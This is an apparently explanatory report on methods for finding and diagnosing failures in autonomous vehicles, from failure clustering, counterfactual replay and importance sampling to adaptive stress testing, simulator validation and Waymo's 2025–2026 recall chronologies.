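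AI judges do not remove the difficulty. Seegers and colleagues had two models rate the same explanations. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted one in five incidents, while Claude Sonnet 5 accepted one in nine. Claude had also written the explanations, so it may have favoured them.

### Grouping failures by cause

Grouping failures by fault lets engineers investigate and repair each fault once, even if it caused forty failures. Grouping is easiest when the failures look alike. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing driving software in simulation, removes near-duplicate failures and groups the rest by events such as another car braking in the same lane. It puts two failures in which one car cuts in front of another into the same group, even if the distances between the cars differ slightly.

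But failures that look alike can have different causes. If a car hits a vehicle that cut in front of it, the car may have detected the vehicle late, or its brakes may have responded slowly. One fault can also cause failures that look different. The stop-sign fault, for example, could lead to a near miss with a road worker on one trip and a collision with oncoming traffic on another.

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, group failures by their likely cause. A model that handles images and text generates an explanation of each failure from pictures taken before and after it. A language model then groups the explanations several times, using differently worded instructions, and merges the results.

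They tested this on 100 simulated videos of robots failing at kitchen tasks, and the groups covered all eight kinds of failure that experts had already defined for those videos. The individual explanations were less reliable. Another language model judged that they agreed with the experts' explanations in 76% of the simulated videos and 57% of a smaller set showing real robots. The groups can therefore look right even when many of the explanations behind them are wrong.

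Imperfect groups of failures can still guide repairs. Gupta and colleagues used them to choose 40,000 extra training samples for an indoor robot, taking more from places with featureless walls or thin objects. The robot's failure rate fell from 46% to 18%, but only to 34% when they collected the same number of samples evenly. They also point out that there is no single correct way to group failures, so the number of "different causes" in a fleet's records depends partly on how finely someone sorts the failures.

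### California's disengagement reports

An early attempt to compile statistics on causes ran into this problem. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) analysed the reports that companies testing automated cars had filed with the California DMV for September 2014 to November 2016. The reports covered 12 manufacturers, 144 vehicles, 1,116,605 miles, 42 accidents and 5,328 disengagements, in which control passed from the software to the human driver.

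Each company used its own format, and many descriptions were only a few words long. Banerjee and colleagues converted the scanned pages to text and built a dictionary of phrases that pointed to particular faults. They gave each report the fault label it shared the most phrases with, or "unknown" if no label fitted. For example, "software module froze" counted as a software fault, and "didn't see the lead vehicle" as a recognition fault. They then sorted the labels into two classes, machine learning and the computing system.

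By their count, machine learning caused 64% of disengagements (about 44% from perception and 20% from planning and control), and hardware and software problems in the computing system caused 33.6%. Disengagements per mile fell as companies drove further, but these rates can't be used to rank the companies because they tested on different roads and decided for themselves what to report.

The 64% probably describes only about a quarter of the disengagements. The published breakdown by cause leaves out Mercedes-Benz and Bosch, which together filed about 3,400 of the 5,328 reports. It also leaves out GM Cruise, and nearly all of Tesla's reports are classed as "unknown". The four remaining companies filed 1,431 reports, and combining their figures gives 64%. Among these four, machine learning accounted for 88% of disengagements at the parts maker Delphi but only 3% at Volkswagen, where most reports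 concerned the computing system.

The perception figure also depends on how Banerjee and colleagues defined perception problems. They included outside events such as roadworks, cyclists and bad weather, because the car has to interpret them from its sensors. They therefore counted a Waymo report of a "recklessly behaving road user" as a machine-learning fault. In one accident, a Waymo car decided to give way to a pedestrian but did not stop, so the driver took over and braked, and another car hit it from behind. Banerjee and colleagues say the recorded cause of the disengagement was either a reckless road user or "incorrect behavior prediction", and only the second is a fault in the car.

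### Linking perception errors to glare and rain

Some failures can't be traced to a single faulty line of code. A lidar may work as designed and still miss a car when the road is wet and reflective. Engineers call the wet road a triggering condition because it exposes a limit of the design. They look for such conditions by comparing many perception errors instead of investigating each one.

Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, did this at Bosch with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from possible causes to their effects. Experts drew the arrows. Weather affects the road surface and the lighting, these affect reflections, and reflections affect whether the lidar misses an object. Another arrow runs to missed objects from occlusion, where one object hides another. The data supply the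 strength of each link by simple counting:

$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{conditions}) = \frac{\text{objects missed under those conditions}}{\text{all objects present under those conditions}}$$

The researchers then searched separate test data for scenes to which the network assigned a low probability, and asked the experts what might explain them. For missed objects, the experts could suggest a new condition in 33 of 62 such scenes, most often heavy traffic or vehicle dimensions. Adding traffic density to the network cut the number of improbable scenes by about a quarter. Adding a variable for whether vehicles were parked, stopped or moving increased the number, so the experts rejected it.

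A link in such a network can reflect a correlation in the data rather than a cause. Suppose a car's software misses 4% of pedestrians in the dark and 1% in daylight, and rain makes no difference. If half of the pedestrians it meets in the rain appear in the dark, but only a tenth of those it meets in dry weather do, it will miss 2.5% of pedestrians in the rain and 1.3% in dry weather. Rain seems to nearly double the miss rate, but the difference is due to darkness, so improving the software's handling of rain would not reduce it.

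Darkness is a confounder here, meaning something that affects both the supposed cause and the error. Comparing rain with dry weather separately for day and night would remove the false effect, but only if the log records the lighting. In the Bosch data, traffic density was a confounder. Heavy traffic makes vehicles hide one another and is also associated with more missed objects, so part of the apparent effect of occlusion may come from traffic. Adee and colleagues add that traffic density may itself stand in for an unrecorded condition.

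The data must also cover both of the conditions being compared. Of the Bosch data points, 199,645 came from highways and only 863 from urban roads, so the experts could not tell whether the type of road mattered. The 103 simulated crashes that Sun and colleagues' method could explain allowed no comparison between wet and dry roads, because they all happened in rain or snow. The method listed loss of control among the causes of every crash, but someone would have to rerun the same scenes on a dry road to find out how much the slippery road contributed.

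## Can trial data reveal failures that did not happen in the trial?

Rerunning a recorded scene with something changed is also the main way to find failures that did not happen in the trial. Engineers can remove the safety driver's intervention from a recording, alter the speeds and positions in it, or have a program search for disturbances that would lead to a crash. Because these reruns happen in simulation, each failure they produce is a prediction that is no more reliable than the simulator.

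### Removing the safety driver's intervention

Counterfactual replay simulates what would have happened in the few seconds after a safety driver took over if the driver had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) gives an early example. It covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix with a safety driver in 2019, and 65,000 miles without one.

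Waymo gives its driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the safety driver took over, along with the recorded sensor data, and simulates the path the car would have taken. It then checks whether this path overlaps with the recorded path of another road user. If it does, the recorded path may no longer be realistic, because the other person was responding to what the safety driver did. Waymo therefore replaces it with a path from a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision, and checks again.

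Suppose a car begins to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The safety driver can tell that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, so they take over and keep the car moving. In the first simulation the car slows down, and the vehicle behind, which had no reason to slow in reality, drives into it. A real driver would probably have braked, and the model of human behaviour allows for this.

More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts in total, including very minor ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car.

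| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

In the actual contacts alone, the cars' main problem appeared to be other drivers hitting them from behind. The simulated contacts add a large group of collisions with crossing and turning vehicles, probably because a safety driver can brake for a vehicle that pulls out ahead but can do little about one approaching from behind. Five of the eight most severe contacts were simulated.

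In four of the simulated collisions, the Waymo car was slowing for a right turn, with its indicator on, when another vehicle tried to pass it on the right. The safety driver took over each time, so this type of failure appeared in the counterfactual replay but not in the trial's record of actual collisions.

Each replay still depends on an assumption about how other people would have reacted. Waymo's model gave one fixed response to each situation, although real drivers differ in how fast they react. In the head-on case, another driver was going the wrong way down the road at night. The simulated Waymo car stopped, but the replay ended in a 29 mph impact because Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to avoid it. An alert driver might have swerved. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive", and point out that a replay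 without a collision could have ended in one if the other driver had been distracted.

The simulations may also undercount collisions. Waymo used the model of human behaviour only when the first simulation showed an overlap. The model could therefore remove a collision but not add one where another driver would have reacted badly to something the Waymo car did.

Schwall and colleagues ran the replays with the software that was on the car at the time. Waymo had used these takeovers to improve later versions, so a clean result from the latest one would have shown little about how it handles new situations. The company still keeps the events as tests for later versions, which can reveal regressions.

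Waymo has also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of human drivers' crashes, which its own trials never recorded. When the software replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's action, 8% of the simulations ended much as the original crash had. In all of those, another vehicle struck the software-driven car from behind. Waymo warns that reconstructing a single crash from a police report alone leaves considerable uncertainty.

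### Letting other road users react

Offline shadow mode runs new software over stored logs. It is a form of open-loop replay because the software's plan never moves the car. However bad the plan is, the software next receives the view recorded in the log.

Open-loop replay hides errors that build up, because the software's plans don't move the car. Suppose the software steers slightly too far left, so that the car would drift by 10 centimetres every second. Each plan looks almost right in replay, but a car following those plans would be a metre out of position after ten seconds. Closed-loop simulation carries out each plan, works out what the sensors would detect from the new position, and makes other road users react.

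Open-loop scores also often penalise reasonable alternatives to what the recorded driver did, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared open-loop and closed-loop scores for a handful of driving systems. Open-loop scores based on distance from the recorded path did not correlate with closed-loop performance. One that took safety into account correlated strongly, but still ranked some systems in the wrong order. Closed-loop tests can take hours for each system, so a good open-loop score may be a useful first filter.

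Some simulators let the tested car move but keep everyone else on their recorded paths. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by running four driving systems in 656 pairs of simulations. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements in one simulation in each pair and could brake in the second.

With recorded traffic, 195 runs included a collision that was not the tested system's fault. Nearly all of these were rear-end collisions in which a recorded vehicle drove into a car that had slowed down or left its original path. When those vehicles could brake, only nine remained. Collisions that were the tested system's fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference that could be due to chance. An engineer investigating the collisions from recorded traffic would therefore have spent most of the time on failures the simulator had created.

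Li and colleagues have not tested whether their model of reactive traffic matches real driving. Each vehicle in the model follows its recorded path until something blocks it, then brakes according to a standard formula. When the researchers replaced this traffic with a few simpler vehicles, the collision outcome changed in about half of the runs, compared with 5% to 6% when they repeated the original runs. The lighter traffic may account for some of that change.

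The images are another source of error, because once the car leaves its recorded path, the simulator has to create views that no camera recorded. Li and colleagues mark a moment as trusted only if the car is close enough to the recorded path for the system's object detection to work nearly as well as it does there. About 36% of the collisions that were the tested system's fault happened at untrusted moments, so poor images may have caused some of them.

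Even the trusted images are not equivalent to real ones, because they are compared with simulated images from the recorded path rather than real images. One system, UniAD, scored 0.380 for detection on real images but only 0.265 on simulated images from the same path.

### Changing the details

A recorded event is a single concrete scenario, and the car may have come through it safely only by luck. Suppose a van pulled out 20 metres ahead and the car stopped in time. Engineers can rerun the event with the van 15 metres away, with the van pulling out half a second later, or with the car travelling faster. Trying ten values for each of six properties gives a million combinations, so developers often use a program to choose which ones to run.

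*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test program modelled on evolution. The program runs random scenarios and favours those in which vehicles often change their plans because of one another, especially in ways that earlier scenarios did not produce. It combines these scenarios and alters the starting positions, speeds, destinations and traffic-light timing. It rejects unfair tests, such as those where two vehicles start too close together to avoid a crash. The same approach could start from recorded events instead of random scenarios.

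In these tests, the driving software controls several vehicles at once. Cavaleri and colleagues give an example in which a car avoids a vehicle that follows a fixed script, but two cars running the same software collide because each keeps adjusting to the other. Two such cars would rarely meet in a small trial but would meet often in a large fleet in one city. Cavaleri and colleagues also argue that programs that search directly for collisions and traffic violations tend to find the same problems repeatedly.

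*CriticalScenes* (2026) adds vehicles on a collision course to ordinary driving recordings and generates manoeuvres that would avoid the crash. Developers can use these to train the driving software.

Such changes can easily go too far. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that an oncoming car can always swerve across at the last moment and cause an unavoidable collision. Developers learn almost nothing from finding that their car crashes in this scenario. They also need to know how likely the scenario is.

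### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates how often a system will fail by testing dangerous scenarios more often than they really occur, then giving each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Here $p(x)$ is again the frequency of scenario $x$ in real use, $I(x)$ again marks whether the car fails in it, and $q(x)$ is the frequency with which the tester chooses it. After $N$ tests, the estimated probability of failure, in the standard form given by *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026), is

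$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

The aggressive cut-ins from the earlier example make up one in 10,000 scenarios on real roads and cause a failure one time in 100. A random sample of 10,000 scenarios would contain about one cut-in and have only a 1% chance of showing the failure. If the tester instead makes half of the 10,000 tests cut-ins, about 50 of those 5,000 tests will end in failure. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is therefore 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one failure per million scenarios, which is the correct rate for cut-ins.

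$p(x)$ comes from the fleet's logs. If cut-ins are twice as common on the road as in the logs, the true risk from them is twice the estimate, however many simulations the tester runs.

The estimate can also be badly wrong if the tester concentrates on the wrong scenarios. Suppose the car also fails in one in 100,000 ordinary scenarios. The 5,000 ordinary tests have a 95% chance of missing it. The estimate would then stay at one failure per million scenarios, although the true rate is about 11 per million. If the ordinary failure did appear once, its weight of 2 would raise the estimate to about 200 per million.

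The tester could not see this problem from the usual result, because 50 failures of equal weight give a standard error of only about 14%. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes in general terms how a sampler can produce many failures and a small margin of error without ever reaching the region where failures are most probable.

### Searching for likely failures

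The Stanford AI Lab distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A directed search for failures can be much faster than random testing. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues introduced faults into driving systems from NVIDIA and Baidu. Their program found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none.

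Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way for a system to fail. A program controls disturbances such as sensor errors, wind or the movements of other vehicles, and learns by trial and error which ones earn the highest reward. It receives a fixed reward if a run ends in failure. Otherwise, it receives a penalty that grows with how far the system was from failing, which helps the program improve on near misses.

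At each earlier step $t$, the program also receives $\log p(x_t)$, the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance $x_t$ it chose, so improbable disturbances lower its score. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the highest-scoring run that ends in failure is the one with the most probable sequence of disturbances.

Lee and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that prevents collisions between aircraft, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. They also built a variant of the method that runs two systems side by side and looks for disturbances that make only one of them fail. Developers can use it to search directly for regressions by comparing new software with the old version.

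Diffusion-based failure sampling tries to find a varied set of failures. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, use a diffusion model, a type of model common in image generation that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data. The method has four steps:

1. Draw disturbances at random, according to how likely each one is thought to be.
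2. Simulate each disturbance and measure how close the system comes to failing.
3. Train the diffusion model on the most dangerous ones, typically the worst 30% to 50%.
4. Draw new disturbances from the model and repeat, with a stricter standard for what counts as dangerous.

Delecki and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated lunar lander that fails about once in 1.8 million runs under random disturbances. For comparison, they first collected 1,000 failures by random testing, which took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. After training, adaptive stress testing caused a failure in 91% of its runs, and diffusion-based sampling in 67%. But the failures from adaptive stress testing resembled only 3% of the 1,000 failures from random testing, compared with 88% for diffusion-based sampling.

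Diffusion models can miss types of failure too. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) trained a separate model for each scenario because a single model missed collisions with vehicles coming from some branches of the road.

### The Stanford and Torc truck study

Researchers had mostly demonstrated these methods on simple driving software, which fails fairly easily. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests both on a commercial planner for driverless trucks. The team came from Stanford University and Torc Robotics, a trucking technology company that also supported the work. In their simulation, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while a program adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

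| Method | Runs | Runs ending in a collision | Average log-probability of the errors | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | n/a | n/a |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

The commercial planner was much harder to make crash than a simple driving model that researchers often use as a baseline. That model crashed in 40% of runs with random errors. Both search methods had 1,000 training runs before the 300 in the table, which makes the comparison with random testing a little less favourable to them. They still found collisions that 2,000 random runs did not.

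Neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash on a road. The 94.6% measures how well a program learned to cause collisions, and it depends heavily on the program's settings. In preliminary runs, changing only the learning rate, which controls how much the program adjusts at each training step, cut the collision rate from 96% to 3%.

The collisions from adaptive stress testing also required far less likely errors. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a gap of about 1,380 between them corresponds to a factor of roughly $10^{599}$ in likelihood. Each total covers only the time up to the collision, so differences in run length may explain part of the gap. Warner and colleagues found that the errors behind the diffusion-based collisions were about as likely as those in the random tests. An engineer might reasonably address those few collisions before hundreds of very improbable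 ones.

Adaptive stress testing also tended to repeat the same pattern of errors. To cause a collision, the errors had to shift the other vehicle's apparent position to the left, but the program had also learned to shift it to the right beforehand, which served no purpose. A repair aimed at this pattern might prevent nearly all of its roughly 284 collisions without fixing any other fault. The diffusion-based collisions were more varied. Warner and colleagues counted nine and judged that in four the truck could not have braked hard enough to stop in time. They attributed the other five to the planner.

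The repetition helped with diagnosis. Warner and colleagues reduced 300 failures from adaptive stress testing to three typical patterns of error, and replaying these patterns caused collisions in every scenario they tried. The trained program also caused a collision in every run when they moved the cut-in five metres closer or further away. The weakness evidently did not depend on the exact details of one simulation.

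Warner and colleagues specified the size of the position errors rather than measuring them from a fleet. They used a bell curve centred on zero that widens with distance. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the standard deviation along the road is 2 metres. They treated this spread as an upper limit, arguing that a truck whose sensors meet the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This spares developers the expense of measuring the errors of each type of sensor.

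The argument is weakened because the limit applies only to the error at each moment. In the model, successive errors are independent, so random ones tend to cancel out. But a badly aligned sensor could shift every estimate in the same direction for minutes. Such a shift could stay within the limit and still be more dangerous than the 2,000 random runs suggest. A developer with fleet data could check for this by comparing the trucks' live estimates with more accurate positions calculated afterwards, and then use the measured errors in the search.

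A search can find only failures that result from the disturbances it controls. For example, a search that changes only the apparent position of the nearest vehicle will never reveal that a truck ignores hand-held stop signs. An unsuccessful search also does not prove that no failure exists, a limit that Lee and colleagues say applies to search methods generally.

### Does the simulator match the road?

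Warner and colleagues did not examine how much their simulator differs from a real road. Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical test for such differences that compares the failure rate in real scenarios with the rate in similar simulated ones. The tester first decides how large a difference in failure rates is acceptable and how confident they need to be that the true difference is no larger.

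In their worked example, which uses invented numbers, a failure is a near miss. The car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated scenarios, a rate of 2.25%. The tester wants 95% confidence that the two rates are within 2 percentage points of each other. The observed difference is 1.15 points, which looks acceptable, but both rates are uncertain because they come from limited samples. The standard error of the difference is

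$$\sqrt{\frac{0.034 \times 0.966}{500} + \frac{0.0225 \times 0.9775}{2000}} \approx 0.0088,$$

or 0.88 points. With this much uncertainty, the confidence that the rates are within 2 points is only 83%, and the simulator fails.

Running more simulations does not help much. When Zhao and colleagues double the simulated scenarios to 4,000, with 102 near misses, the confidence rises to 91%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios, so even unlimited simulation would leave a standard error of 0.81 percentage points. In the example, the developers then improve the simulator, which just passes with 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%).

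The improved simulator next runs 50,000 scenarios and gives a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 3.0%. This interval describes only the simulator. The car's near-miss rate on the road could fall outside it, because the test allowed the simulator to be wrong by up to 2 percentage points.

The test is least useful for the rarest and worst failures. A sample of 500 road scenarios will usually contain no crashes. If the simulator also produces none, the two rates match, but that is almost no evidence of whether the simulator can reproduce a crash. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation does not work for rare failures, and that a small or unrepresentative road sample can lead a tester to approve an inaccurate simulator.

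Zhao and colleagues note that equal failure rates can also come from "very different failures". Suppose that in every 1,000 road scenarios a car has 30 near misses with pedestrians at night and four with vehicles cutting in. A simulator that renders dark streets too clearly and makes other drivers too aggressive might produce four near misses with pedestrians and 30 with vehicles cutting in. Both rates are 3.4%, so with enough data the simulator would pass a test that compares only overall failure rates. Engineers who relied on it would work on cut-ins and would not fix most of the danger to pedestrians.

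Comparing the rates separately for each type of failure would expose this error, but would need far more road data, since 17 near misses split among five types is only three or four of each. Zhao and colleagues also suggest treating the simulator's two kinds of error differently. A simulated failure that could never happen on a road wastes an engineer's time, whereas a real hazard that the simulator does not reproduce could kill somebody.

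Engineers can also rebuild each recorded near miss in simulation and check whether the simulated car nearly crashes in the same way. A failure that never happened in the trial has no recording to compare with. Engineers can stage some of these failures on a closed course, as Waymo does for collision avoidance, but only those they can stage without endangering anyone.

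## How were faults in a large driverless fleet actually found?

Waymo publishes little about the faults it finds, but it must describe some of them to the government. When a company in the United States decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo owns all the affected cars and sends them new software, sometimes months before it files the report, so a "recall" doesn't require the cars to go back to a workshop.

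Each report includes a chronology from which a reader can usually work out when a fault first caused a known failure and how long the repair took. It is harder to learn when the fault entered the software or who noticed it. Waymo writes these chronologies itself and has an interest in appearing to have been in control. Readers can partly check its chronologies for some of the six recalls it filed in 2025 and 2026 against accounts from a school district, federal investigators and a passenger.

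### Gates and chains

The first of these recalls, in May 2025, concerned cars that hit gates or chains across their path. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions either to how the software detected the barrier or to how it responded, so the recall probably covers more than one fault. Waymo reported 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury.

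NHTSA began investigating in May 2024. Waymo says it had already identified the problem and was working on software updates. This is credible because a collision with a gate shows up clearly in the car's log. But Waymo did not finish installing the new software until 26 December 2024, seven months after the investigation began and just over two years after the first collision on the list.

Waymo decided on the recall four months later, "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". The date of a recall is therefore a poor guide to when the company found the fault. It isn't clear that Waymo would have filed this recall if NHTSA had not been asking questions.

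### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until the bus has finished loading. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began setting off too early after stopping for these buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces this to a regression in its 20 August software release.

The cars already had a feature that made them get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on to clear the way. An engineer testing the feature and the prediction change separately could easily have missed the problem, because neither was obviously wrong by itself.

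Waymo installed the release on most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then carried on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found this event through what it calls field monitoring, but only later recognised it as the first known failure from the new fault. In October, engineers investigating a rise in the rate of such events identified the cause. On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a repair ahead of its normal release schedule. It installed the repair on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known failure.

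The engineers seem to have found this fault from a rising count rather than from any single clip. Suppose a fleet normally has two cases a week of a car passing a stopped school bus. If the events are independent, eight or more should occur by chance in only about one week in 900. An engineer who sees such a week soon after a software release has good reason to suspect the release, even if each event looks minor.

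The timing made this comparison harder, because the release came out around the start of the school year, when the cars would have met many more school buses anyway. The useful figure is the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the number of encounters for each car.

People outside the company noticed the behaviour too. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) shows that the regulator opened its investigation on 17 October because of a media report from Atlanta. In the reported incident, a car came out of a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of a bus while students were getting off. This happened on 22 September, the same day as Waymo's first known event, but the descriptions differ enough that the two may be separate incidents.

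The regulator reasoned that a failure one person had happened to film had probably also occurred elsewhere, because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. The school district in Austin, Texas, later confirmed this by listing 19 incidents. Waymo's chronology omits both the Atlanta report and the investigation, and dates the engineers' discovery of the cause only to "October", so an outsider can't tell whether they found it before or after the regulator became involved.

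Few road hazards are monitored by dedicated cameras, but Austin's school buses can carry external cameras that photograph vehicles passing an extended stop arm. The school district therefore had evidence that did not depend on Waymo's software or on a passenger noticing.

### Violations after the repair

The 12 traffic citations that Waymo linked to the fault date from 25 September to 14 November 2025, before the company had finished installing the repair. The district's list includes later dates. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district's lawyer wrote that five of the 19 violations came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo had reassured the district about software updates.

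Those five do not show that the repair failed, because Waymo only began installing it on 5 November and some cars kept the old software for up to 12 more days. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials pointed to at least three incidents after installation was complete. Waymo had validated the repair before releasing it, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

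One later incident probably had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin in clear daylight on 12 January 2026. The car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

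The August regression made cars move because they seemed to be in the way. In January, the car stopped and requested help, and a remote worker gave the wrong answer, so changing the software's priorities would not have prevented the violation. The request may point to a weakness in perception, and the worker's answer to a weakness in the remote service, but a camera on the bus would record the same violation in either case. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, which somewhat supports Waymo's comparison with people.

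In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA had found that most of the incidents it knew about happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. This is weaker evidence against the repair than it may seem, because the period after the repair was much longer. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the repair. If the regulator counted incidents up to November 2026, the later period contained roughly 40 school weeks.

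Suppose NHTSA counted 100 Waymo school bus incidents, 60 of them after the repair. The rate would have fallen from 4.4 a week to 1.5, a drop of about two thirds, even though most incidents came after the repair. But if all 60 happened by the end of March, the later rate would be about 3.2 a week and the drop less than a third. NHTSA has kept the real totals confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't make this calculation. Waymo has said it has received no citations since March, which suggests improvement, though a car can pass a bus without being cited.

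### Flooded roads

Waymo reacted much faster to a single event on 20 April 2026. An empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The fault was in the car's response to the water, not in its perception software. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes it as a defect affecting higher-speed roads, where its cars may slow but not stop for such water.

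The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. These limits restricted the operational design domain but left the fault in place. Four days later, Waymo decided on a recall. It was still developing a final repair when it filed the report on 6 May.

The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with software dating back to 17 March 2022. Waymo gives the same starting date in its recalls for gates and for freeway construction, so the date probably marks the start of the vehicle population rather than the introduction of any one fault. The report establishes only that the fault was present by April 2026.

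A fault like this could stay hidden for a long time, because it appears only when a car meets deep water on a fast road. Waymo describes its April restrictions on when and where its cars drove as "additional", so some were already in place. Those earlier restrictions may have kept the cars away from the conditions that would have revealed the fault. Once engineers knew about it, they could search old logs for cars that had detected deep water and driven on. Waymo's report lists no earlier event and does not mention whether anyone ran such a search.

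### Freeway construction zones

Waymo had plenty of freeway experience before its cars started driving into roadworks. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, employees, journalists and other guests had ridden on freeways for more than a year before paying customers could. The company had also tested on closed courses and in simulation.

The first known event came in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, when a car drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone. Five more cars did something similar on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee began meeting the next day, as the company explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company restricted freeway driving until it had measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures.

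On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into lanes with active construction. All the cars run much the same software, so a closure that the software misinterprets can affect every car that arrives there. This also makes such events hard to count as independent failures. The measures adopted after Phoenix had evidently not been enough. They may have helped more with closures planned in advance, which a company can add to its maps, than with cases where a car misinterpreted the cones beside it.

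SFist (2026) quotes a passenger's post that week describing a ride in which the car sped up among construction trucks while police chased it. The ride may have been one of the seven, but Waymo did not say which incident led it to pause freeway rides.

According to Waymo's recall report, the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The repair improved recognition, changed those priorities and made cars slow down if they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. It began installing the new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June, 11 weeks after the first event in Phoenix. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction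 zones* counts this as the company's sixth recall.

### The return of the freeway problem

About three months after Waymo finished installing the June repair, its cars were entering closed freeway lanes again. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, based on the recall notice. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars entered lanes coned off for construction.

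*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the next day, a car tried to overtake police who were slowing freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The California DMV then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Its spokesperson called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and cited repeated entries into construction zones where people were working. Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide the following week, and on 19 November it filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

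The June repair was meant to prevent at least some of these failures, because it should have helped cars recognise construction zones and the three cars on 9 November drove into lanes closed for construction. Waymo's descriptions of the two defects also overlap heavily. In June, the problem was entering a freeway construction zone and driving through it at speed. In November, a car could enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

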